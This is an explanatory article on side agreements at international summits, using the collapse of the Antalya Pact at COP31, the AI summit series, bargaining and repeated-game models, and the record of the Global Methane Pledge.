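# Side Agreements at International Summits: Climate Diplomacy and AI Governance

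## What is a side agreement, and how does it differ from a summit's main outcome?

International summits are meetings at which heads of government or ministers try to settle matters that no country can settle alone. Many recur on a regular schedule. The countries in the UN climate convention have met almost every year since 1995 at a Conference of the Parties (COP), and a newer series of summits on artificial intelligence began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The main outcome of most summits is a text, usually a declaration or a formal decision, that the participants adopt or sign as a group. A side agreement is any arrangement that only some of the participants, whether two governments or a hundred, make at the summit, around it or because of it. Diplomats often conclude side agreements on the margins, which means at the same place and time as the summit but outside its official programme.

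### One summit, two texts

Türkiye hosted COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, while Australia led the negotiations. The two governments wanted an "Antalya Pact", a pair of cover decisions (the overarching political texts of a COP) to guide work under the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the talks ran almost 50 hours past their scheduled close without reaching consensus, so the pact has no standing. The main dispute was whether to repeat the commitment made at COP28 in Dubai to transition away from fossil fuels. The last draft did not mention fossil fuels, and it kept its references to carbon capture, which opponents saw as an excuse for continued production. The EU, the UK, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected it. According to European Parliament Research's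 *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a Saudi-led group of oil exporters, together with Russia, had blocked any wording on fossil fuels. No COP since 2009 had ended without an overall agreement.

It is unclear how many countries opposed the draft. European Parliament Research puts the number that refused it at more than 130. Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31*, citing the European Commission, describes the same 130 as countries that wanted to reaffirm earlier commitments, which is not quite the same as objecting to the final text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the collapse and report that many developing countries said they were willing to adopt the pact despite its faults. The figure is probably a better guide to how many governments wanted stronger wording than to how many would have left without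 an agreed text.

Meanwhile, countries and organisations were backing a second text, the "35-by-35 Global Electrification Pledge", which aims to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use from about 23% now to 35% by 2035. The presidency's website, COP31 (2026), had published it in September. Two days before the summit's scheduled close, Daily Sabah's *Can COP31 host Türkiye's 'age of electricity' proposal slow global warming?* reported that 75 countries backed it, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Kyrgyzstan, along with about 94 institutions and organisations. Around 80 countries had signed up by the end, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

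The EU and the UK rejected the pact but joined the pledge. The presidency had also put the pledge's 35% target into the first draft of the negotiated text, but the countries that blocked fossil fuel language would not accept a version that referred to "clean energy". The pledge survived as a side agreement, but it is not especially demanding because it does not require the extra electricity to come from clean sources. Türkiye's presidency called such a requirement unnecessary, given what earlier COPs had already agreed. However, Climate TRACE, a non-profit that tracks emissions, estimated that meeting the target would cut about 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon emissions a year without any priority for clean power, and roughly twice that with it.

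Although the pact failed, all parties still adopted other decisions at COP31. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, notes that negotiators extended by three years a work programme on how to treat workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels. A COP adopts many decisions under separate agenda items, and its draft rules automatically move most unfinished items to the next session.

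### The consensus rule

Under the consensus rule, a meeting adopts a text only if no participant formally objects. This is a little weaker than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. A determined chair can also stretch the rule, as Mexico did at Cancún in 2010 when it declared a text adopted despite Bolivia's open objection.

The COPs use consensus as much by accident as by choice. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, the parties could not agree on rule 42, the voting article in the draft rules of procedure. According to Miljö & Utveckling, they have applied the draft rules without that article ever since, which in practice means deciding matters of substance by consensus.

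The usual complaint is that consensus produces the lowest common denominator. The reasoning is easy to set out. Rank the possible texts by strength, *x*. Each government *i* has a strongest text that it would tolerate, its ceiling *cᵢ*. If every government prefers some text to none, the meeting can adopt anything up to the lowest ceiling in the room and nothing above it:

*x* ≤ min(*c₁*, *c₂*, …, *cₙ*)

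The least willing participant therefore sets the limit, however many others would go further, whereas a majority vote would put it near the middle of the range of positions. For example, Goodfellow (2026), arguing for a fallback vote in *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table*, recalls that the draft text at Glasgow in 2021 called for a phase-out of unabated coal power, while the adopted text called for a "phasedown" and set no deadline.

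This model does not fit Antalya, because some governments there also had a floor *fᵢ*, the weakest text they would accept over no text. A deal then needs an *x* between the highest floor and the lowest ceiling. The EU's floor included a mention of fossil fuels, which Saudi Arabia's ceiling excluded, so no such *x* existed. Consensus can thus yield a weak text or no text, depending on whether the more ambitious side is prepared to leave without a deal.

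Negotiators trade across subjects, but both versions of the argument treat the talks as if they had only one. A country may accept more on emissions if it gets more on finance, which is one reason consensus has sometimes produced large results. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* reports that Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, defended the consensus rule after Antalya by pointing to the Paris Agreement, which he credited with helping to lower projected warming by 2100 from almost 5°C to 2.6°C.

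Changing the rule is hard. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, complained in the same report that "you also need consensus to change consensus". Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed amending the climate convention to allow voting. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) records that the meeting put their proposal on hold on its opening day.

A side agreement avoids the rule because only those who join need to agree to its text. Governments that dislike it can stay out, but they then promise nothing, and they may be the ones whose conduct matters most.

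### The forms a side arrangement takes

The electrification pledge is a coalition pledge, a commitment that a group of governments, sometimes with companies, joins voluntarily. Typically a host or a few sponsors write the text beforehand and invite others to add their names. Those who join later have little say over the wording, and the sponsors have good reason to make it easy to accept. Pakistan's representative at Antalya welcomed the pledge partly because it imposed no binding national targets and no extra reporting.

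A bilateral deal is an arrangement between two governments, binding or not. Each side can bargain over exactly what the other will do and make its own promise conditional on the other's. Officials often finish negotiating months ahead but wait to announce the deal until the leaders meet, as the United States and China did with their climate announcement in Beijing in November 2014, just after the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

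A technical working group consists of officials or experts who work on a defined problem between leaders' meetings or at a level below them. It seldom commits a government to a policy. It produces things like a common measurement, a test method or a draft that ministers can later sign. Some groups belong to the forum itself, such as the Telecommunications and Information Working Group and the Digital Economy Steering Group of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how APEC scheduled these two groups' meetings around its ministerial events in July 2026. When only some of a summit's participants set up a working group, it is a side arrangement in the sense used here.

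Side events, which are distinct from side agreements, are the panels, launches, workshops and receptions held around a negotiation. A panel can be useful even if no one makes a new commitment there. Taillandier, Groen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the formal spotlight*, reviewed 31 articles on side events at environmental negotiations, most of them about the climate COPs, and found 26 functions that the literature attributes to them. On their account, side events differ from other informal contact because someone organises them.

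Governments like to announce side agreements at summit events, but taking part in an event does not mean joining the agreement. On the afternoon of 10 November, ministers spoke about the electrification target in a plenary hall at Antalya, and Carbon Brief listed what each had committed to. Norway was "happy to confirm" that it was joining, while Pakistan and Fiji "welcomed" the target. The EU and the UK praised electrification but endorsed nothing. The EU joined a week later, on 17 November.

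### What each kind of document obliges a government to do

Whether an agreement is legally binding is separate from how many countries join it. Countries usually choose between a treaty, a non-binding memorandum and a joint statement.

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and bars them from using domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. Many treaties require ratification after signature, which in many countries means a vote in parliament, and they enter into force once enough states have ratified. Until then, a signatory only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that breaks a treaty in force must end the breach and make reparation to the others for the harm, though often no court has the power to order either.

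A non-binding memorandum of understanding can look much like a treaty, with numbered paragraphs, a division of tasks and two signatures. The difference is that the participants don't intend to be legally bound, which careful drafters signal by writing that they "will" or "intend to" do something, where a treaty would use "shall". Governments like these documents because they can take effect at once and usually need no parliamentary vote. A government can also leave one without breaking the law. It stays in only because leaving would do its reputation some harm or end whatever the other side was supplying.

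A joint statement is looser still. Governments issue it together, often without signing it, to record what they agree on and what they intend to do. It creates no legal duty to act, but other governments, journalists and negotiators at the next summit can quote it back to the governments that issued it.

A document's title does not settle whether it is legally binding. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a binding treaty. In a 1978 case between Greece and Turkey, the court accepted that a joint communiqué could in principle be a binding agreement, but found from the terms and circumstances of theirs that it did not commit them to bring their dispute to the court.

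Main outcomes and side agreements both come in all these strengths. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it requires each country only to prepare and submit an emissions target, not to meet it. European Parliament Research calls the decisions COP31 adopted "binding". Most international lawyers use the term more strictly, treating a COP decision as legally binding only where the underlying treaty gives the COP that power. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes international AI commitments as largely soft law, meaning norms that governments agree on and are expected to follow, without a legal duty to do so.

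A non-binding agreement can still lead to prompt action. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, rests on a non-binding declaration that had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Within days, Tanner and colleagues report, the State Department had invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. A few weeks later, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Founding an international organisation ordinarily requires a treaty, which places greater legal obligations on signatories than a non-binding declaration does and usually takes longer.

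### The forums

Six forums recur in the discussion of climate and AI. They differ in the support they can offer a side agreement, and the most important difference is whether a forum has staff who keep working after the summit ends.

| Forum | Members | Rhythm | Decision rule | Permanent secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPs (UN climate convention) | Nearly 200 parties, including the EU | Yearly | Consensus, for want of an agreed voting rule | Yes, in Bonn |
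| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK and US; the EU also takes part | Yearly | Consensus by custom | No; the yearly presidency runs it |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yearly | Consensus by custom | No; the yearly presidency runs it |
| APEC | 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the US, China and Taiwan | Yearly leaders' meeting, with ministerial and working-group meetings through the year | Consensus; commitments voluntary | Yes, in Singapore |
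| AI summit series | No fixed membership; the host invites | Irregular, every 6 to 16 months so far | No formal rule; each government decides whether to sign | No; ad hoc support |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society also present | July 2026 and May 2027 | A forum for discussion, with no voting on commitments | None of its own; UN staff support it |

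The AI series is the least settled of the six. The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* dates the next summit to 21 and 22 June 2027, so the gap between summits has grown each time. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, which the Swiss president confirmed in New Delhi when he announced the Geneva summit, according to Swissinfo. Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) adds that the Emirates will co-chair the Geneva meeting, as India did in Paris a year before hosting its own summit.

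The series has little continuity beyond that overlap between hosts. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) recommended a small permanent core team and a "troika" in which the previous, current and next hosts would plan together. In a July paper with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series had hosts lined up through 2028 but still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

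Each host can therefore change the summit's theme and format. Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and budgeted about 6 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that, to save money, there will be no meeting of heads of state and government. That leaves any deals to ministers and officials.

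The UN dialogue, by contrast, has universal membership but a short mandate. Its next session takes place in New York a month before the Geneva summit, and Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has so far authorized no meetings after that one.

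## Why can a small deal be easier to reach at a recurring summit?

Many governments wait for a summit to conclude a bilateral deal, even though they could negotiate it through their embassies and send a minister to sign it. One reason is that meetings are easy to arrange at a summit, but the date, the presence of rivals, the range of subjects under discussion and the prospect of meeting again may matter as much. In a 2014 column for Project Syndicate, Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, sorted what summits achieve into formal outcomes, useful byproducts and positive atmospherics. He considered the US-Chinese climate announcement, a byproduct, the biggest news from that year's APEC meeting.

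### Many meetings on one trip

Among *n* participants there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 28 governments form 378. Meeting separately would take 378 trips, one for each pair, while a summit takes 28, one for each delegation. The delegations will not hold all 378 meetings, because a leader who gave each of the other 27 half an hour would spend 13.5 hours in meetings. But any pair that wants to meet needs only a room and a time when both are free.

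Suppose a meeting is worth *v* to a pair of governments. A special trip costs them *c*, while an extra meeting at a summit that both attend anyway costs only *k*. They would make the special trip if *v* > *c*, and they would meet at the summit if *v* > *k*. The meetings that exist only because of the summit are therefore the ones in between:

*k* < *v* < *c*

Between friendly governments, *c* is mostly time and money, so the meetings a summit adds are probably useful but of modest value. Between rivals, *c* may be mostly political, and even a very valuable meeting may not happen.

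Wang (2022), in *Bilateral Meetings at Bali*, counted 28 bilateral meetings among G20 leaders over three days at the 2022 summit in Indonesia. The leaders of Brazil, Mexico and Russia did not attend, which left 120 possible pairs of national leaders, or 136 counting the EU. If no pair met twice, between a fifth and a quarter of the possible pairs met. Three-quarters of the meetings paired a developed country with a developing one. Only two were between G7 members, whose leaders hold their own annual summit. This fits the cost argument, since a shared trip is worth most to governments with few other occasions to meet.

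The opening weeks of the UN General Assembly each September work the same way on a larger scale. In 2017 the UN had 1,455 confirmed reservations for bilateral meetings over five days and 62 more for the days after, according to the United Nations' *Highlights of Press Briefing by Brenden Varma*. IISD (2017), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, wrote that 1,528 meetings "took place", but this is probably also a count of reservations, because the two totals are so close. UN Geneva (2023) put that year's total at more than 2,000. When the week began in September 2026, governments had requested about 1,000, according to *New York on adrenalin* (Harisi, 2026). These figures do not show a decline, because some count requests and others count reservations or meetings. They also don't measure what, if anything, the meetings produced.

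### A date and an audience

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon has no special merit as a meeting time, but people picked it because they expected the other person to pick it. Schelling called such solutions focal points.

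Manulak (2022), in the *Introduction* to *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, argues that conspicuous dates do the same for governments. Manulak had developed the idea, an extension of Schelling's, in a thesis, *Continuity and change in international institutions*. The main example is the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The UN chose 1992 because it was twenty years after its first environment conference, in Stockholm. No new crisis explains why governments acted that year, since most of the problems had been building for at least a decade and the solutions had been circulating for at least five years. The process produced three conventions, including the climate convention. More than a third of all global UN environmental treaties date from two two-year periods, one in the early 1970s and the other in the early 1990s.

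Another chapter of the book, *It's About Time*, models the problem as a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. A hunter who thinks the other will join with probability *p* should go for the stag only if 4*p* ≥ 3, or *p* ≥ 0.75. In diplomacy the hare is ordinary business, and the stag is a reform that takes months of staff work and fails if others do not put in the same effort. A summit date that every government knows in advance raises *p*, because each can expect the others to be preparing too.

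It is unclear how far this applies to a small deal at a yearly summit, because Manulak's figures concern global treaties and a twentieth anniversary is rarer and more conspicuous than an annual meeting. Governments may also hold back finished work for the occasion, in which case the date affects when they agree but not whether they do.

For side agreements, the audience may matter more than the calendar. Leaders travel with journalists and want something to tell them, and the host wants its summit to look productive. Officials can use this pressure to get a decision from a ministry that would otherwise delay it. But the pressure favors whatever is ready in time, so thin or recycled announcements are likely alongside serious ones. A yearly summit is also a soft deadline, because negotiators who miss it can try again the next year.

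### Meeting without an invitation

Asking a rival for a meeting can look like weakness, and so can accepting. Druckman and Wallensteen, in *Summit Meetings*, observe that people sometimes see a leader who accepts the other side's invitation as "bowing", although they may instead see the trip as brave. Governments have often avoided this problem by meeting on neutral ground, in places like Geneva, Vienna, Reykjavik or Malta. A multilateral summit is an easier solution because both leaders have another reason to be there, and neither has to admit to wanting to talk.

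Two examples come from the UN week of September 2026. According to Geo News' *Six big takeaways from a turbulent week of UN diplomacy* (2026), Iran's foreign minister and two American envoys exchanged proposals through mediators, in the first such talks since a ceasefire collapsed in July. Donald Trump also held his first in-person talks with Delcy Rodríguez, who became Venezuela's interim president after American forces seized her predecessor. The week's diplomacy, including the Iran talks, produced no breakthrough on a major conflict.

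This kind of cover has limits. GZERO Media's *Three Key UNGA Meetings We Won't See* argued in 2019 that leaders can talk more freely in the UN's corridors than at a formal bilateral summit, but it was about meetings that were not going to happen, starting with one between Trump and Iran's president. The two men did not meet, even though both attended the assembly. The host country can also keep people out, as the United States did in September 2026 when it withheld a visa from Sudan's army chief. And a meeting that carries little political risk is weak evidence of good intentions. A leader who flies to a rival's capital takes a political risk, which is partly why such visits attract so much attention.

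### Trading one issue for another

Governments A and B are considering two deals. Each deal would benefit one of them a good deal and cost the other a little:

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| First deal | +4 | −1 |
| Second deal | −1 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

B would reject the first deal and A would reject the second, but both would accept the package. Away from a summit, different ministries usually handle the two subjects, and an energy minister has little reason to accept a loss so that the trade minister can gain. Heads of government can make that exchange, and at a summit they meet while both subjects are under discussion.

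The example assumes that each government can weigh its gain on one subject against its loss on another, and it treats each government as a single person. In practice, B's loss of 1 falls on a particular group, perhaps an industry with influence in parliament, that gets no share of the 4. A also has little reason to complete the second deal if the first takes effect earlier, because it has already collected its 4.

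*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines moves of this kind across a range of international cases. It starts from the premise that the lists of issues and parties are themselves choices. Adding an issue can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, the set of terms that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone. If A insists on a third item worth +1 to A and −4 to B, the package above becomes +4 for A and −1 for B, and B walks away. A powerful government can also use an added issue to extract a one-sided gain, by making something the other side needs conditional on a concession that side would otherwise refuse.

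Adding parties can also make a deal possible. Sebenius gives a formal example in which the owner of a business with an uncertain value wants to sell to a buyer who dislikes risk even more than the owner does. As an illustration, suppose the business is worth 100 on average. The owner would accept a guaranteed 90 for it, but the risk makes it worth only 80 to the buyer, so there is no sale. In the standard model that Sebenius uses, splitting the business equally among *n* identical buyers cuts their combined discount for risk from 20 to 20/*n*. Three buyers together could pay up to about 93, which is enough for a deal. Governments that share the cost of an unproven technology spread risk in much the same way. Potential partners are nearby at a summit, but each new member brings its own demands, which limits the coalition's size.

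Sebenius adds that complexity, transaction costs and the need for information can upset any of these calculations. These problems are serious at a summit, where leaders have little time and may not have studied the second issue.

### The expectation of another meeting

A deal also has to hold after the delegations go home. The usual model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Both receive *R* if they cooperate and *P* if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater receives *T* and the other receives *S*, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. If they play once, then whatever one player does, the other does better by cheating, so both cheat and are worse off than if they had cooperated.

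Repetition can change this. Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Suppose too that each cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Keeping the deal is worth *R* in every round, or *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cheating brings *T* once and *P* ever after, for a total of *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). The first total is at least as large as the second when

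*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the values Robert Axelrod popularized in computer tournaments around 1980, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5.

Suppose the governments discount the future by a factor of 0.8 a year. If they meet annually, *δ* is 0.8 and the condition holds, because keeping the deal is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9. If they meet every four years, *δ* is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the condition fails, because keeping the deal is worth about 5.1 and cheating about 5.7. On these numbers, the longest workable gap between meetings is a little over three years. The 16-month gap between the AI summits in New Delhi and Geneva is well within that limit.

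The result depends on the assumption that players can discover and respond to cheating only at the next round. Real governments can cancel a payment or impose a tariff at any time, so whether a deal holds depends on how fast they detect a breach and respond to it. A yearly summit helps mainly when it reveals a breach, for instance because ministers have to report on progress in front of the others. The model also assumes that nobody mistakes an honest delay for cheating. If such mistakes can happen, a rule of never cooperating again after an apparent breach will eventually end a deal that both sides were keeping.

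The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. A leader who expects to lose the next election may care little about the summit after it. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they did, both would cheat in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This is a disadvantage of forums with a fixed end, such as the UN dialogue on AI. Even when the condition holds, repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because constant mutual cheating is also a stable outcome of the game.

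Small deals are easier to enforce, an advantage the two-player model doesn't show. When one of two governments cheats, the other can penalize it by no longer carrying out its own half of the deal. In an agreement among nearly 200 countries, a government that stops cutting emissions in protest hurts all the others, not just the one that cheated.

### Does meeting in person change anything?

Most of these arguments assume that a conversation on the margins of a summit can affect what governments do. *Does UNGA Matter?* (Patel, 2023) surveys the research on face-to-face diplomacy, and the largest numbers in it come from studies of trade. One study covered 13,207 visits to and from France between 1977 and 2007. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. French exports were about 8% higher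 when a French official had visited. In a study of trips by French, German and American heads of state from 1948 to 2003, exports were 8 to 10% higher.

Leaders like to visit countries where business is already growing and companies have contracts ready to sign, so part of the 8% probably reflects the choice of destination. Patel, too, considers a causal link likely but hard to establish. The figure is also an imperfect guide to summits, because most of these were dedicated visits, the expensive kind that a meeting on the margins is meant to replace.

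Experiments on negotiation have produced mixed results. In one, 80 students bargained over business deals either in person or electronically, and their results did not differ significantly. A meta-analysis of many studies found more hostility and lower profits in virtual negotiations. Both were published before video calls became routine. More recent work on the UN climate, biodiversity and ozone talks during the pandemic reported that delegates found trust harder to build online. Overall, this evidence supports meeting in person rather than remotely, though Patel describes the effects as not huge. It does not show whether a recurring summit works better than any other in-person meeting.

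*Proximity Matters* (Arias and Bare, 2025) came closer to an experiment. Each year the UN draws one country by lot to take the first seat in the General Assembly hall, and the rest follow in English alphabetical order. Two alphabetical neighbours may therefore share a desk one year and sit in different rows the next. Arias and Bare compared how similarly pairs of countries voted when they sat together and when they did not. Desk neighbours were closer by 0.023, about 3% of a standard deviation, on a scale of foreign policy positions estimated from votes. The effect fell to 0.016 after controlling for trade, aid and alliances. After also controlling for common language, religion and colonial history, the estimate was −0.006 and not statistically significant.

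If the lottery had made seating independent of history and culture, controlling for them should hardly have changed the effect, yet it disappeared. The draw can only bring together countries that are near each other in the alphabet, and only 474 of 19,544 possible pairs ever shared a desk. Arias and Bare also had to reconstruct the seating for 1990 to 2016 because the charts were missing. Voting alike is also very different from signing a deal.

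Their results for different kinds of pairs give less support to the idea of political cover. Among the quarter of pairs that had voted most alike the year before, those seated together became slightly more similar. Among the quarter that had been furthest apart, those seated together became less similar, by 0.032 or 0.060 depending on the controls. Arias and Bare suggest that closeness may make disagreements more prominent. Sitting together may help governments that already get along, but do nothing for those that don't, or make matters between them a little worse.

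Druckman and Wallensteen studied one pair of rivals over a much longer period. They listed 103 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, many of them on the margins of gatherings such as the G20 and APEC, and compared the yearly totals with data on armed conflicts. They concluded that conflicts prompted meetings but that the meetings did not help to manage the conflicts. This is a demanding test, because a summit could produce a useful agreement on trade or science without stopping a war. The list also counts three days in Tehran in 1943 the same as the ten minutes that Obama and Putin spent together in Brisbane in 2014. Still, the study does not support the idea that meetings on the margins of summits transform a hostile relationship.

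Side events are better documented because organisers register them. Xie, Escher and colleagues counted 4,688 at the climate COPs between 2003 and 2023 (*Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics*). Schroeder and Lovell had earlier found that 60 to 75% of side events related directly to items under negotiation (*The role of non-nation-state actors and side events*). *Functions of COP side-events in climate-change governance* (2010) analysed surveys of more than 2,000 participants and organisers at COP13 and COP14, which indicated that the events benefited people at the COP. But the respondents had chosen to come, so they were probably inclined to think well of the events.

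In their review, Taillandier and colleagues group the functions of side events under setting, processes, outcomes and impacts, and suggest that one function can build on another. For example, two officials who meet at an event might later work on a text together. That is plausible, but a list of functions does not measure how often any of them leads to an agreement. Access is also uneven. Xie and colleagues found that developing countries made up 78% of the parties at COP28 but hosted only 25% of the energy events, perhaps because organising one takes staff and money.

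### Would they have met anyway?

The main doubt about all five mechanisms is that governments choose whom to meet, and those close to a deal are the ones that ask for a meeting. Agreements would then cluster at summits even if summits did nothing to help produce them. Neither Wang's count nor the UN's can rule this out, because nobody knows how many of the meetings would have taken place elsewhere.

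The doubt looks justified in at least one case. The American and Chinese presidents had hoped to sign a trade deal at the 2019 APEC summit, but Chile cancelled the summit shortly beforehand because of unrest, and the two governments signed the deal in Washington two months later. Both wanted the deal enough to make a special trip for it (*v* was greater than *c*, in the terms used earlier), so the summit would have affected only the date and the setting.

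Australia and China resumed high-level talks in 2022, and at each level the first conversation took place at a multilateral event. The defence ministers met at a security conference in Singapore in June, the first ministerial meeting in more than two years. The foreign ministers met at a G20 gathering in July, and Anthony Albanese and Xi Jinping met at the G20 summit in Bali in November. The thaw began after Australians elected a new government in May, so the willingness to talk did not come from any summit. China lifted its economic sanctions in stages, on barley in August 2023 and on wine in March 2024, so Wang overstates the Bali meeting's effect by crediting it with ending years of sanctions. Albanese did not visit Beijing until a year after Bali, by which time the trip was much easier to defend at home.

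## What have coalitions launched at climate summits achieved?

Governments choose which pledges to join, and those already planning to act are the most likely to sign. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a pledge works. Stronger evidence would show that members did more after signing than they would have done anyway.

### The Global Methane Pledge

Methane breaks down in the air within about a decade, but until then it traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide, so cutting methane emissions is one of the quickest ways to slow warming. In 2021 the United States and the EU drafted a pledge to cut them. They announced it that September at an online meeting of major economies, with support from seven other countries. Their envoys spent the next six weeks recruiting, and around 100 governments had signed by the launch at COP26 in Glasgow. In *Global Methane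 Pledge*, a fact sheet for the German think tank NewClimate Institute, Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) count 159 national governments and the European Commission as signatories.

The Global Methane Pledge's terms made it easier to recruit countries. Signatories aim to cut the world's methane emissions from human activity by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030, but the target is collective, so no country has its own target to meet. They promise only voluntary action and better emissions inventories. When Australia joined in 2022, its government stressed that the commitment was non-binding and ruled out new laws, taxes or levies to reduce livestock emissions, although half of the country's methane comes from farming. The government projects that Australia's methane emissions will fall by about 1.5% over the decade.

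China, India and Russia did not join the Global Methane Pledge. China emits more than twice as much methane as the United States, the largest emitter among the signatories. Instead of joining, it promised a national methane plan in a joint statement with Washington. Hoppe and Scheewel estimate that the signatories produce 61% of global methane emissions, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts their share above 50%. Methane inventories are uncertain enough to explain the difference.

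Funding followed the pledge, but far less than its target requires. Philanthropies promised $328 million at Glasgow. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (2025), written with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), puts total spending on methane cuts at an average of $13.7 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. Meeting the target would take about $127 billion a year by 2030. Those years are also too early for the spending figure to show much of the pledge's influence.

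Monitoring of methane leaks has improved more than the response to them. In 2023 UNEP began using satellites to find large leaks and alert the governments concerned. According to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), only about 12% of these alerts received a reply in 2025, and a reply does not mean that anyone fixed the leak. In countries that had named an official to receive the alerts, the rate was nearly a third, compared with 2% in countries that had not. Naming an official looks like an easy way to get more replies, though the governments that have done it were probably keener to begin with.

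Ministers also review progress at the COPs. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Pledge Ministerial* (2025) reports that over 45 countries took part in the meeting at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, which is fewer than a third of the pledge's members.

The UNEP report's projections show how far there is to go. Emissions were about 352 million tonnes in 2020.

| Scenario for 2030 | Million tonnes of methane | Change from 2020 |
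|---|---|---|
| Projection when governments negotiated the pledge | 383 | +9% |
| Current legislation | 369 | +5% |
| National plans carried out in full | about 325 | −8% |
| Pledge target | about 245 | −30% |
| Every available technical measure, in every country | about 240 | −32% |

Governments' written plans would therefore deliver about a quarter of the promised cut. The target is still technically possible, but only if countries outside the pledge also take nearly every available measure.

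The IEA estimates, more pessimistically, that signatories' combined methane emissions will rise by about 15% between 2020 and 2030 if they merely meet their national climate plans under the Paris Agreement. UNEP's estimate covers the whole world and assumes that governments carry out all the measures in their climate plans and separate methane plans, while the IEA's is based on signatories' overall climate targets. Many of those targets allow emissions to grow as long as they stay below a "business as usual" forecast.

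The projection for 2030 has at least fallen by 14 million tonnes since the negotiations. The UNEP report attributes this to new waste rules in Europe and North America and to slow growth in gas markets. The pledge had no obvious effect on the gas markets. It may have helped bring about the waste rules, but the governments that wrote the pledge were among those that wrote the rules, and they may have wanted the rules anyway.

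Hoppe and Scheewel found no evidence that signatories have done better than other countries. They compared ten large emitters in each group from 2020 to 2024, and emissions fell in one signatory and three non-signatories. The test is crude because it compares very different economies over only four years. It also counts a country as a failure if its emissions rose by 2%, even if they would otherwise have risen by 4%. But a pledge with a strong effect should probably have produced a visible difference by now.

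The record of individual countries is more mixed. Nigeria had methane policies before it joined, but membership seems to have sped them up, and the country introduced new regulations in 2023. By contrast, the IEA reports that American oil and gas companies now have until January 2027 to comply with various methane rules, and that Congress has postponed a charge on methane emissions until 2034.

### Additionality and double counting

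Additionality is the extent to which a pledge causes action that would not have happened without it. Double counting means crediting the same emissions cut to more than one pledge. Low additionality and double counting can both make the effect of a set of pledges look much larger than it is.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and its national climate plan would cut 20 million of them by 2030. At a COP it joins a pledge to close coal plants and a clean power pledge, each of which would save 25 million tonnes. Both pledges refer to the same power plants, so the 25 million should count once. The national plan already included closing some of those plants, for a saving of 15 million. The pledges therefore add only 25 − 15 = 10 million tonnes, and the total cut is 30 million. Adding the plan and both pledges together would give 70 million, because it counts some of the same savings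 more than once.

Even the 10 million tonnes may overstate the pledges' effect. If cheap solar power would have closed plants worth 6 million tonnes anyway, the pledges caused a cut of only 4 million. Most published estimates account only for the overlap with the national plan, because analysts can find it by reading the plan, but they have to guess what would have happened without the pledges.

The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and researchers, first estimated that the methane pledge would cut methane emissions by 48 million tonnes beyond national plans. It lowered the estimate to 34 million tonnes after finding that the EU, the United States and Canada had already planned for much of their share.

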